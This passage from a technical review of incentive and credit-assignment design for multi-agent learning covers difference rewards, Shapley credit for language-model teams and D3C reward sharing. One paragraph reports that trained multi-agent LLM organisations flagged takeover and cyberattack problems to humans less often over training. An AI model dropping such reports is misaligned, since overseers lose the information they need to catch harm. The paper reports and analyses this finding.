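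The study's measure of welfare is open to objection because it counts only the mixed states that the population passes through before everybody plays the same way. For the example above, when players always copy whoever does better, the formulas give a score of about 25,900 with no reward, 38,600 with the break-even reward and 23,000 with slightly more. The long-run share of cooperation in these three cases is zero, one half and one. The break-even reward scores highest largely because the population drifts among mixed states for a long time and adds welfare at every step. Full cooperation scores below no cooperation because some of the reward money is lost and because the score leaves out what the players gain once they all cooperate. A designer who cared about the long run would choose a reward slightly above break-even, which is also about the cheapest way to get nearly full cooperation.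 For inefficient rewards, part of the reported gap therefore comes from how the study adds up welfare, although the warning against paying for cooperation at any price doesn't depend on that.

### Objectives that are out of reach

To compare two incentive schemes, the designer needs to know the value of $G$ under the behaviour each produces. This usually means predicting an equilibrium, and Kwon and colleagues note that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. That makes it at least as hard as any other problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. A large game may also have several equilibria, and learning agents may settle at none of them, as happened on Carissimo and colleagues' Braess network, where drivers kept cycling between routes. Even agents that all share one reward have to arrive at the same optimum without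 a controller.

This is a worst-case result. Drivers who take turns choosing routes on the Braess network find an equilibrium easily, and a designer can often train the agents and see what they do. But the designer has to do a separate training run for every candidate scheme.

The designer faces a different limit if the agents' payoffs are private and the agents can lie about them. Payments can make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others report, but only for some objectives. Kevin Roberts proved this in 1979, and Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give an exact statement. There are at least three alternatives, and finitely many. Agent $i$ values alternative $a$ at $t_i^a$, and its payoff is that value plus any payment. The values can be any real numbers, and every alternative wins under some set of values. If payments can make honesty a dominant strategy,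 the chosen alternative must maximise

$$\sum_i \lambda_i t_i^a - \kappa(a).$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are fixed in advance, with none negative and not all zero, and $\kappa(a)$ is a fixed handicap for each alternative.

The designer can therefore maximise a weighted total, but not the payoff of the worst-off agent. In our two arrangements, with payoffs of (9, 1) and (4, 4), the worst-off rule picks the second, which costs agent 1 five points. Agent 1 will be honest only if the payment it receives is at least 5 higher in the second arrangement than in the first. Suppose instead that agent 1's true values are 2 and 0, while agent 2's are still 1 and 4. The rule then picks the first arrangement, because its lowest payoff is 1 rather than 0. But agent 1 can claim values of 9 and 4 to get the second arrangement, losing 2 points and gaining the extra payment of 5. To prevent this, the payment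 difference must be at most 2, so no difference keeps agent 1 honest in both cases.

Kwon and colleagues summarise the theorem too broadly, as showing that weighted sums are the only objectives a designer can be sure of optimising. The theorem doesn't restrict a designer who already knows the payoffs or who writes the agents' rewards. Mishra and Sen also reproduce an example with values between 0 and 1 in which a different kind of rule works, but they prove that limiting values to such a range doesn't help if the rule has to treat all alternatives alike. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the result to some agents whose payoff is not simply value plus money, provided that participation is voluntary and the designer pays no subsidies. Without any payments, a rule that can select three or more alternatives must let one agent dictate the outcome if every set of preferences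 is possible.

### When nobody may lose

Yan and colleagues study a regulator who knows the payoffs but has no money of its own. Each agent adjusts a number, such as a price, in whatever direction raises its payoff $f_i$. The regulator adds a tax or subsidy $y_i$, and these must sum to zero (budget balance). No agent may end up below its payoff at the old equilibrium $x_{\text{bs}}$ (individual rationality), because it might otherwise leave. At the new state $\hat x$ this means $f_i(\hat x) + y_i(\hat x) \ge f_i(x_{\text{bs}})$ for every agent. Summing over the agents removes the transfers:

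$$\sum_i f_i(\hat x) \ge \sum_i f_i(x_{\text{bs}}).$$

However the regulator defines welfare, the plain total must not fall. Yan and colleagues prove that this is the only restriction on the target for three or more agents, assuming smooth payoffs and suitably concave payoff and welfare functions. With two agents there is one more condition.

If agents can transfer payoffs like money, even a designer who cares most about the worst-off agent may do best by raising the total first and then sharing it out. Starting from (9, 1), agent 1 can give agent 2 four points, which leaves both with 5, more than either gets at (4, 4). Transfers can't turn (4, 4) into (9, 1), because the total is only 8. Agents can't transfer minutes of travel in this way.

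The study also reports an "agent priority paradox", in which giving one agent more weight in the welfare function can leave nobody better off. In its two-agent example, the payoffs are 0 and −16 before the regulator acts. With equal weights, the best target has payoffs of 12 and −20, which raises the total by 8. A transfer of 8 to agent 2 then leaves both agents 4 points better off. If agent 2's weight rises to 0.72, the target moves to about −7.3 and −8.7. Agent 2 gains 7.3 points but must transfer all of them to agent 1 as compensation, which returns both agents to their original payoffs. In simulations with three firms, the range of weights that produced a net gain to share narrowed as the firms' interactions grew stronger.

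The paradox depends on the regulator scoring payoffs before the transfers. If the regulator scored them afterwards, it could keep the equal-weight target and give agent 2 the whole surplus of 8.

### Who may set the objective

If one party owns every router on a network, it can choose $G$ alone. When the agents serve different people, one option is to require individual rationality, which lets each owner refuse a scheme that makes its agent worse off. But this protects whoever already does well. The owner of the agent with 9 points can block a move to (4, 4), however unfair others think the starting point is.

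Another answer is to combine the views of everyone affected. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) recommends methods from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, with a transparent process so that people can see how much weight their values receive. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes the difficulties with this approach. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem and its successors show that any rule for consistently ranking outcomes from individual rankings violates some mild, reasonable condition. Voting also cannot settle who gets a vote. Seth Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view to discover, so the designer's decisions about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them shape the result. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), Kevin Baum and Slavkovik similarly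 argue that aggregating people's views only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see.

Even a plain sum requires choosing whether to count agents or owners. If each car is an agent, summing over agents gives a company with 90 cars 90 times the weight of a person with one, and the company can gain influence by adding cars. Counting each owner once removes that incentive, but gives the company's 90 passengers the same combined weight as a single driver.

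*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* also describes a less ambitious approach, in which people agree on principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement instead of having a system aggregate their views continuously. They would have to revisit those principles as their values changed.

A coordinator may also have aims of its own. Morales and Biccari (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Optimization Framework for Decentralized Learning with Coordination Constraints*, state that influence openly. Their agents train a shared model with parameters $\Theta$. Each agent has its own loss, and the coordinator adds criteria of its own. With $\bar C$ for the average of the agents' losses and $\bar S$ for the average of the coordinator's criteria, the system minimises

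$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar C(\Theta) + \lambda\,\bar S(\Theta).$$

The coordinator has no influence at $\lambda = 0$ and nearly all the influence as $\lambda$ approaches 1. A unique minimum is Pareto optimal, meaning no other choice improves one criterion without worsening another. But these criteria include the coordinator's own, so a Pareto-optimal result can still leave every agent worse off than it would be without the coordinator.

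## Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

If a designer can write the agents' rewards, the simplest scheme is to give every agent $G$. In the traffic example, a router trained on total travel time leaves the crowded shortcut because doing so reduces the total. But with hundreds of agents, each agent's reward depends almost entirely on what the others do. An agent's reward may fall after a good choice because another agent made a bad one.

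Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a solution to this, which they called collective intelligence, or COIN. Each agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, and the designer looks for local rewards that lead the agents to a high $G$ and that each agent can learn from quickly.

### The difference reward

Let $z$ stand for what all the agents do, and $z_{-i}$ for the part that agent $i$ does not influence. Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, call a local reward $g_i$ *factored* if

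$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff G(z) \ge G(z') \quad \text{whenever } z_{-i} = z'_{-i}.$$

In words, if everything outside agent $i$'s influence stays the same, the agent raises its own reward exactly when it raises $G$. It would not be enough to require only that $G$ rise whenever all the agents' rewards rise together. The four drivers' own travel times meet this weaker condition, because any change that shortens all four trips also cuts the total, yet the drivers end up at 320 minutes.

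Giving everyone $G$ is factored, but the signal is noisy. The *difference reward* subtracts the value that $G$ would have if agent $i$'s part were fixed at some constant $c_i$, such as "stay at home":

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i).$$

The early papers call it *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. To see that it is factored, take any $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s part. The subtracted terms are then equal, so

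$$D_i(z) - D_i(z') = G(z) - G(z').$$

The second term therefore cannot change which action is best for the agent. With all four drivers on the shortcut, the total is 320 minutes. Without one of them, the other three would take 60 minutes each, or 180 in total. That driver's difference reward is −140, which counts 80 minutes for its own trip and 20 for the delay to each of the other three. If it moves to the A route, the total falls to 295 and its reward rises to −115, so both improve by 25 minutes.

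The second term removes noise. If $G$ adds up many roads, nights or regions, every part the agent did not affect appears in both terms and cancels. Agogino and Tumer use *learnability* to mean how strongly a reward responds to an agent's own actions compared with everybody else's. A purely selfish reward can be perfectly learnable, but it usually isn't factored.

They tested this on simulated planetary rovers, which small neural networks steered towards points of interest. An observation's value was the point's value divided by the squared distance, and only the closest rover's observation counted towards $G$. If a point has a value of 100 and two rovers observe it from squared distances of 25 and 50, the point adds 4 to $G$. A selfish reward gives the rovers 4 and 2. The difference reward gives the closer rover 2, because the other rover's observation would have added 2 to $G$ without it,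 and gives the farther rover nothing. With ten rovers and fixed points, the rovers trained on selfish rewards improved quickly and then stalled, while those trained on $G$ learned slowly and eventually overtook them. Rovers with difference rewards did best throughout, by up to 600% in the most favourable comparison.

### A bar with seven nights

The best-known test is a version of the economist Brian Arthur's bar problem. Each week, every agent picks one of seven nights to visit a bar, which is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. A night with $y$ visitors is worth $y\,e^{-y/6}$, which is highest at six visitors, and $G$ adds up the nights. A designer might pay each visitor an equal share of the night's value, $e^{-y/6}$, or the difference that the visitor made:

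| Visitors | Value of the night | Equal share | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.820 | +0.607 | +0.387 |
| 6 | 2.207 | +0.368 | +0.034 |
| 7 | 2.180 | +0.311 | −0.027 |
| 12 | 1.624 | +0.135 | −0.135 |
| 24 | 0.440 | +0.018 | −0.058 |

If one of the 12 visitors had stayed away, the night would have been worth 1.759. The equal share still gives that visitor a reward of 0.135 for coming, while the difference reward gives about −0.135.

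Wolpert and colleagues used 168 agents, four times as many as the seven nights can comfortably hold. With equal shares, agents always prefer the emptiest night, so they spread out until each night has 24 visitors and the week is worth about 3.1. The best week, worth about 13.2, has six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The difference reward can lead there because the penalty for joining a crowd shrinks once the crowd is well past 12, so an agent on an overcrowded night does the least harm by moving to an even more crowded one.

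In the experiment, each agent kept running estimates of the nights' rewards, much as Carissimo and colleagues' drivers did for routes, and explored less as time went on. The experimenters compared three reward rules over 50 runs, in one version where all nights counted equally and in another where only one night counted:

| Reward | One night counts | All nights count |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Optimal, over 4 times as fast as the global reward | Optimal, over 30 times as fast as the global reward |
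| Global reward for everyone | Optimal after 1,250 weeks | Optimal after 6,500 weeks |
| Equal share of the night | Poor, and worse with learning | Poor, and worse with learning |

The difference reward therefore needed fewer than about 310 weeks in one version and 220 in the other. It also needed less information, since an agent only had to know the attendance on its own night, while computing the global reward required the attendance on all seven nights. When only one night counted, dividing each night's reward equally among its visitors produced a tragedy of the commons, because that night gave every visitor some reward and the others gave none.

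### When agents move together

The bar suits the method because the agents affect each other only through crowding. Wolpert and colleagues designed a second experiment to make the method fail. Each "leader" had two "followers" who always attended on the leader's night. The value of a week depended on which nights the three members of each group attended.

Suppose a leader and two followers score 10 as a group if all three attend on Monday and 4 if they all attend on Tuesday. To calculate the leader's difference reward, the designer removes the leader from the formula but leaves the followers on the night they followed it to. If the two followers alone would score 9 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, the leader's reward is 10 − 9 = 1 for Monday and 4 − 0 = 4 for Tuesday. The leader therefore chooses Tuesday, and the group scores 6 points less than it would have on Monday. The two-line proof no longer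 applies, because the subtracted term changes with the leader's choice. If the designer removes all three agents together, the subtracted term is the same on both nights, so the leader chooses Monday.

The designer can therefore treat agents that affect each other as one group and give them a shared difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues formed such groups without prior knowledge of which agents followed which. They started with random groups of three and let the agents learn for a while. The program then measured which agents tended to choose the same nights and grouped the most strongly correlated ones together. They called this regrouping *macrolearning* to distinguish it from the learning each agent does from its own reward.

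When the scoring table was built to mislead separately rewarded leaders, performance with random groups started poor and got worse. It jumped to the optimum after the program regrouped the agents in week 500. When the tables were randomly generated, regrouping in week 2,000 caused a brief dip before performance rose to the optimum. Both results are averages over 50 runs.

The test conditions favoured the repair, because followers copied their leaders perfectly and the program knew that every group should have three members. Correlations would be a less reliable guide in a system where agents influence each other weakly or after a delay, or where two agents choose alike only because they like the same nights.

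### Groves transfers and potential games

Economists have a close relative of the difference reward for agents that bear costs of their own. Theodore Groves described such payments in 1973, and Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, applies them to networks of software agents. Agent $i$ chooses an action $x_i$ at a private cost $C_i(x_i)$. The designer pays it

$$t_i = G(x) + h_i(x_{-i}),$$

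where $h_i$ can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action. The agent is left with $G(x) + h_i(x_{-i}) - C_i(x_i)$. It can't influence the middle term, so it maximises $G$ minus its own cost. That is also what a designer would want who cared about $G$ minus everybody's costs, and the designer never has to learn what those costs are. If $h_i$ is $-G(x_{-i}, c_i)$, the payment is exactly the difference reward.

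In Grassi's example, the outputs of two agents should add up to a target. Producing output has no cost for agent 2, but it has a cost for agent 1 that only agent 1 knows. Both agents receive larger rewards as the total error shrinks. At the equilibrium, agent 1 produces nothing and agent 2 produces the whole target, which is the solution with the lowest cost.

These rewards create a *potential game*, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. For difference rewards, the two-line proof shows that this function is $G$. If the agents take turns and each makes only changes that raise its own reward, then $G$ rises at every step. With finitely many actions, the agents must therefore stop at an equilibrium. This argument doesn't cover agents that all move at once, like the drivers who kept switching routes together. Grassi's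 guarantee for simultaneous moves requires a smooth, convex problem and small enough steps. If $G$ is a sum over agents, the steps must shrink as the number of agents grows.

With real payments, unlike artificial rewards, it matters whether the money paid in and out balances. If the city charged each of the four drivers for the delay they caused the others, each would still pay for 10 minutes at the ideal even split, or 40 minutes' worth in total. A toll on the shortcut alone would collect nothing at that split. Grassi's transfers do not balance either, and he leaves open whether agents would agree to take part. For a router or a rover, the reward is a number in a training program, so the method fits such agents better than agents whose own rewards the designer can't replace.

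### From learned critics to language models

Difference rewards are one answer to the *credit assignment* problem, which asks how much each agent contributed to a joint result. In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks choose the actions, the designer often has no formula for $G$ without an agent's action and can't replay the world to find out. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses a second network, a *critic*, to predict the value $Q$ of a set of actions. It compares the agent's action with the average over everything the agent could have done:

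$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')\big).$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action. The subtracted average does not depend on the action the agent took, so it plays the same role as the second term of the difference reward. Researchers disagree about whether such refinements are necessary. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which agents trained on the team's reward alone performed as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment.

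The issue has come up again in teams of language models, where each action is a whole message. A designer can't list every message an agent might have written, but can often rerun the team. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) traces several current methods back to difference rewards.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score of the Solver working alone. The Thinker therefore gets no credit when the Solver would have been right anyway, and loses credit when it misleads the Solver. Under a shared reward, it would get credit for every correct answer.

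On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points with each of four models. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, its effect ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. With a different training algorithm, another model scored 84.4% on MATH500 using this method and 87.0% using the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single run, and the method used extra computation, so these results are weak evidence for individual credit.

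In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object to removing an agent altogether, because the agents after it then receive an empty message, which they would rarely see in a normal run. The resulting error is the same for every message the removed agent could have written, so, like the constant $c_i$, it does not change how those messages rank. But the error makes credit hard to compare between agents, and further runs do not reduce it.

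Their method, C3, replaces a message instead. It returns to the point where the agent wrote it, samples several alternatives from the same agent and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average score after alternative $j$ and there are $n$ alternatives with equally many runs, the credit is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat Q_k.$$

With four runs per alternative, this ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking from 16 fresh runs, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Two rankings from 16 runs each had a correlation of 0.73, so using 16 runs instead of four would have raised the correlation only slightly.

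Chen and colleagues then trained a two-agent team on mathematics with three kinds of credit. The table gives accuracy on MATH500:

| Source of credit | Limit of 512 tokens per message | Limit of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Learned critic (MAPPO) | 69.3% | 88.9% |
| One score for the whole run (MAGRPO) | 74.5% | 89.0% |
| Replaced messages (C3) | 82.8% | 89.5% |

The large advantage almost disappears when the agents have a longer token limit. The model scored 88.5% with that limit before any training, so part of the gain in the middle column may come from learning to fit an answer into 512 tokens. The clearer benefits are lower token use and more stable training. With the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic because it regenerated only the messages after the one it was testing. Training on one score for the whole run later collapsed, and its final model scored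 1.9%. The table gives its result from before the collapse.

### Teams that share one model

The agents in a team are often copies of one model, so training one agent on its reward changes all of them. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had such copies search a collection of documents for pairs of statements that contradict each other. They scored the group by F1, which is $2h/(r+t)$ when the group reports $r$ pairs, $h$ of them correct, and $t$ pairs exist. Reporting another pair raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct exceeds half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.5, an agent should therefore report a pair only if it is more than 25% sure. If the score were just the number of correct pairs, agents would do best to report every guess.

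After 40 training steps, groups reported too many pairs and their precision collapsed, whether agents were rewarded for their own success or the team's. The team reward is factored, so agents trained on it had no incentive to lower the score. More likely, a single number for the whole group gave each agent too little information about which of its claims were wrong.

He and colleagues got better results by paying agents according to their *Shapley value*, an agent's average contribution over every order in which the group could have assembled. With $v(S)$ for the score of a subgroup $S$ of the $N$ agents, it is

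$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

This rule penalises the agent that made a wrong claim. It was the only rule tested that raised precision above the untrained group's, and it also had the highest recall and F1.

Shapley values handle duplicated work differently from difference rewards. If two agents report the same correct pair, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of zero. The Shapley value gives each half the credit. The same situation arises in *s³* (2026), which scores a team by whether at least one member finds the right answer. It does this because averaging the members' results would encourage them to solve the problem separately and then argue for a consensus. If two members succeeded, each would get a difference reward of zero, even though the team needed one of them.

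But the Shapley value is not factored. Suppose agent 2 has found something worth 1 point, and agent 1 can either repeat that finding or find something new worth 0.4. Repeating it leaves the group's score at 1 but gives agent 1 a reward of 0.5. The new finding would raise the group's score to 1.4 but give agent 1 only 0.4. He and colleagues mix some of the group's score into each agent's reward, which weakens the incentive to repeat but doesn't always remove it. A difference reward would give agent 1 nothing for repeating and 0.4 for the new finding.

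In the largest of these experiments, Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run small organisations, with one agent acting as chief executive and up to eight specialists. The agents received no individual credit, and all learned from the same signal, based on the organisation's total reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks held out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, had considered credit assignment so uncertain that they trained only the agent in charge and froze the others.

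The company that built the system reported these figures, without comparing the shared reward with individual credit. The figures show that a shared reward can work for nine agents, but not that it works as well or as efficiently as the alternatives. Nine is also far fewer than the 168 agents with which the shared reward was 30 times slower in the bar. And the nine agents use the same model, so experience from all of them trains one set of parameters, whereas each visitor to the bar had to learn alone.

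### What the designer has to know

Difference rewards take little computation when $G$ is a sum of local parts. A visitor to the bar needs only the attendance figure, and a rover needs only the position of the closest other rover to each point it can see. But a designer who cares about the worst-off agent or about inequality has to collect payoffs from every agent. And if the designer can only measure $G$, as with customer satisfaction, there may be no formula for calculating what $G$ would be without a given agent.

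Good credit also does not make agents take more care over anything $G$ leaves out. In safety tests of Zarov and colleagues' organisations, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. But as training went on, they reported problems to humans less often in two of the three scenarios, one about a takeover and one about a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect this was because nothing in training rewarded such reports, but they did not test that explanation. Individual credit for the same objective would not have rewarded the reports either.

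Rerunning the team takes more computation as the team grows. With four alternatives per message and four runs for each, C3 generates 24 messages to assess every step of a two-agent chain and 760 for a ten-agent chain. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists this growth in computation as the method's limitation. The results were also less informative in the longer chain. Chen and colleagues split the runs for the opening message into two halves and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent chain and 0.01 in the ten-agent chain, mainly because the opening agent in the longer chain only restated the problem, and its wording hardly affected the outcome. More runs don't help if the log leaves out something that matters. For example, an agent that has changed an outside database can't take a different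 path from the same starting point unless somebody restores the database too.

Some agents' contributions can't be measured by removing them. In Li and colleagues' pairs, there is no answer to score without the Solver, so they based the Solver's reward on a blend of the pair's result and the Solver's result when working alone.

Even a perfectly calculated difference reward measures the effect of only one agent's change at a time. Suppose two agents use an old communication protocol, which is worth 1 point to the group. If both switch to a new one, the group gets 3, but if only one switches, they can't communicate and the group gets 0. Each agent's difference reward falls by a point if it switches alone, so both stay with the old protocol. Rewarding them as a pair solves this if they explore the joint switch and the designer knows they belong together. Larger groups can make larger joint changes,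 but it again becomes harder to tell how much each member contributed. Putting all the agents in one group creates the same incentives and the same noise as giving everyone $G$.

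## Redirecting an existing system by sharing rewards

Difference rewards replace the agents' existing rewards, but sometimes it is better to keep those. For example, if a city with self-driving cars that already get their passengers to work quickly decided to cut emissions as well, it would want to reuse the cars' skills. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues asked how far a designer can redirect such a system toward a new goal just by mixing the rewards its agents already have. Each agent learns from a weighted combination of all the agents' rewards, so the designer needs $n^2$ weights for $n$ agents, or 16 for four cars, instead of a new reward function for each agent.

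OpenAI had already mixed rewards by hand for OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. According to Gemp and colleagues, each agent at first kept 76% of its own reward and gave 6% to each teammate, and OpenAI increased the sharing during training until all five received the same mixture. D3C, which Gemp and colleagues developed and Kwon and colleagues extended, instead learns how much of each reward to share.

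### The sharing matrix

D3C works with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Let $\ell_i(x)$ be agent $i$'s loss when the agents' joint strategy is $x$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the share of agent $i$'s loss that agent $j$ takes into account. Agent $j$ then learns to reduce the mixed loss

$$\ell_j^A(x) = \sum_i A_{ij}\,\ell_i(x).$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ divides agent $i$'s loss among the agents, and column $j$ gives the weight agent $j$ puts on each agent's loss. If the first column is (0.9, 0.3, 0.5), agent 1 minimises 0.9 times its own loss plus 0.3 times agent 2's and 0.5 times agent 3's. The identity matrix leaves the system unchanged. If every entry is $1/n$, all the agents minimise the average loss.

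D3C requires budget balance, meaning here that no weight is negative and every row adds up to 1. The mixed losses then have the same total as the original ones, so the agents can't appear to improve by leaving out part of the loss. Since no weight is negative, no agent has a direct incentive to harm another.

### How D3C learns the weights

In its original form, D3C aims for welfare. Each agent controls its own row of $A$ and adjusts it while it learns its strategy. It tries to lower the price of anarchy, which nobody can compute for a large game, so Gemp and colleagues use a local version that considers only the strategies between the agents' current position and their next learning step. They derive an upper bound on it that splits into one term $\rho_i$ per agent. Agent $i$ chooses its row to minimise

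$$\rho_i + \nu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e_i \,\|\, A_i) = \rho_i - \nu \ln A_{ii}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the row in which the agent keeps its whole loss. The second term penalises departures from the original rewards. It is zero when $A_{ii} = 1$, reaches $0.69\nu$ when the agent keeps half its loss, and grows without limit as $A_{ii}$ approaches zero.

The term $\rho_i$ leads to a simple rule: an agent keeps its weights while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises. Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that knows the formulas for all the losses can calculate the best direction of change. Reinforcement learners only see rewards, so they use trials. An agent nudges its row in a random direction and keeps the new weights for $\tau$ training steps, a number it also draws at random. It then computes

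$$\tilde\rho_i = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{G_{\text{before}} - G_{\text{trial}}}{\tau} + \epsilon\Big)$$

from its average returns before and during the trial, where $\epsilon$ is a constant that the experimenters set. The larger this number, the further the agent moves its weights in the direction opposite to the nudge.

Agents start by keeping 99% of their own loss. Gemp and colleagues used the penalty, which seems to be an important safeguard for the original rewards, in only one of their experiments.

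As Gemp and colleagues summarise the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no scheme can guarantee efficiency, budget balance, voluntary participation and equilibrium behaviour together. D3C guarantees only budget balance, and they rely on experiments for the rest. On the four-driver network with the shortcut, D3C brought total travel time close to the optimum, while ordinary learners ended up at 80 minutes each. It also shortened commutes on average across 1,000 randomly generated networks with Braess's paradox. In a game called Coins, an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's type, the other agent loses 2. D3C agents approached the best possible total, though they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while before cooperating again.

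### Which goals the agents can reach

Kwon and colleagues replaced welfare with other global objectives and first worked out which ones any sharing matrix could achieve. They used a two-player dilemma from the D3C study, in which each agent chooses a number between 0 and 1:

$$\ell_1 = x_1^2 + (x_2-1)^2, \qquad \ell_2 = x_2^2 + (x_1-1)^2.$$

Agent 1 can only change the first term of its own loss, so it chooses 0 whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 chooses 0 for the same reason, so each has a loss of 1. If both chose 1/2, each would have a loss of 1/2.

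With sharing, the part of agent 1's mixed loss that it can influence is $A_{11}x_1^2 + A_{21}(x_1-1)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero, and doing the same for agent 2, gives the equilibrium

$$x_1 = \frac{A_{21}}{A_{11}+A_{21}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{A_{12}}{A_{12}+A_{22}}.$$

Equal sharing therefore leads to 1/2 for both. Budget balance limits which other targets the designer can reach, because it requires $A_{12} = 1 - A_{11}$ and $A_{22} = 1 - A_{21}$. Agent 1 ends up below 1/2 if $A_{21} < A_{11}$, and agent 2 ends up below 1/2 if $1 - A_{11} < 1 - A_{21}$, which is the same condition. So unless both agents choose 1/2, the designer can only reach targets where both are below 1/2 or both are above it, and no budget-balanced matrix leads to (0.2, 0.8), for example. For the target (0.2, 0.4), agent 1 keeps 0.4 of its loss and passes on 0.6, while agent 2 keeps 0.9 and passes on 0.1.

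The limit disappears if rows may add up to less than 1, so that some of the loss isn't assigned to any agent. Economists call this *money burning*. To reach (0.2, 0.8), each agent can count half of agent 1's loss and one-eighth of agent 2's, which leaves three-quarters of agent 2's loss uncounted. At this target, agent 1's loss is 0.08 and agent 2's is 1.28, so agent 2 does worse than it did before any sharing. Kwon and colleagues think that whether a designer should insist on budget balance depends on the application. Ignoring some of the loss may be harmless if it is only a number in a training program, but if it is time that somebody spends in traffic, that person still bears all of it.

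Kwon and colleagues ran D3C three times for each target on a grid. It came close to the reachable targets and fairly close to the unreachable ones near them, but it missed by more when the unreachable targets were further away.

They then tested the penalty for departing from the original rewards, using targets between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). A stronger penalty kept the agents' rewards closer to the originals, but it generally worsened both the global objective and the agents' own losses, because it pulled the agents back towards the original equilibrium at (0, 0), which is bad for both of them.

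Sharing does not help in some zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. Kwon and colleagues studied the zero-sum game with losses $\ell_1 = x_1x_2$ and $\ell_2 = -x_1x_2$, whose only equilibrium is (0, 0). Budget-balanced sharing multiplies both losses by the same number, $A_{11} - A_{21}$, so the game stays zero-sum. Agents that follow their gradients circle the equilibrium, and with learning steps of any fixed size they spiral away from it. Even a budget-balanced matrix that changes during learning cannot bring them closer. With money burning, a fixed matrix still fails, but one that changes as the agents move works.

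If all the agents share one goal, any mixture of their losses is a multiple of the same loss. Mixing may change how fast each agent learns, but not what it learns to do. For example, if all routers minimise total travel time, sharing rewards cannot steer them towards lower emissions. Sharing can redirect a system only if the agents' rewards differ but do not conflict completely.

### Three goals for the four drivers

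Traffic meets this requirement. On the four-driver network, Kwon and colleagues compared total commute time, inequality and emissions as goals, along with the sum of the first two. For emissions, they imagined one tree on each of the old routes and two on the shortcut, each absorbing one car's output. The goals favour different arrangements:

| Cars via A / via B / on the shortcut | Total minutes | Inequality | Minutes + inequality | Emissions |
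|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 / 0 | 260 | 0 | 260 | 2 |
| 1 / 2 / 1 | 265 | 35 | 300 | 1 |
| 1 / 1 / 2 | 270 | 30 | 300 | 0 |
| 0 / 1 / 3 | 295 | 22.5 | 317.5 | 1 |
| 0 / 0 / 4 | 320 | 0 | 320 | 2 |

Across ten runs per goal, D3C reduced whichever objective it was given. When the goal was inequality or emissions alone, the drivers' travel times increased, and the table suggests why. Emissions are lowest when two cars stay on the shortcut, which adds 10 minutes to the total travel time compared with the even split. Inequality is zero when everyone takes 80 minutes, so a designer who cares only about equality has no reason to move the drivers from the bad equilibrium.

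Surprisingly, drivers steered towards commute time plus inequality had shorter commutes than drivers steered towards commute time alone. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the inequality term helps D3C settle on the best solution. The numbers in the table support this. If one driver leaves the even split for the shortcut, total time rises by only 5 minutes, but time plus inequality rises by 40, which gives the learners a much clearer signal that they have left the optimum. The benefit depends on the fastest arrangement also being an equal one. On a network where the fastest arrangement makes some drivers wait longer than others, the same term would steer drivers away from it.

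Ten runs are enough to show that the effect is repeatable on this network, but this is only one network with four drivers. The D3C study tested only welfare on its 1,000 random networks.

### Seven agents and a dirty river

Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only while a river is clean, is a harder test because the agents have to learn skills over thousands of steps and at least one has to clean without reward. In this version, each of the seven agents earns a point for every apple it eats, so each does best if the others clean.

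Kwon and colleagues ran D3C with welfare, equity, or the sum of the two as the goal. They compared it with independent learners and with a *prosocial* baseline, in which every agent receives the total reward. The prosocial agents harvested many apples, but two or three of them cleaned constantly while the others ate. With welfare plus equity as the goal, D3C reached about the same welfare with a much more equal distribution, apparently because the agents took turns.

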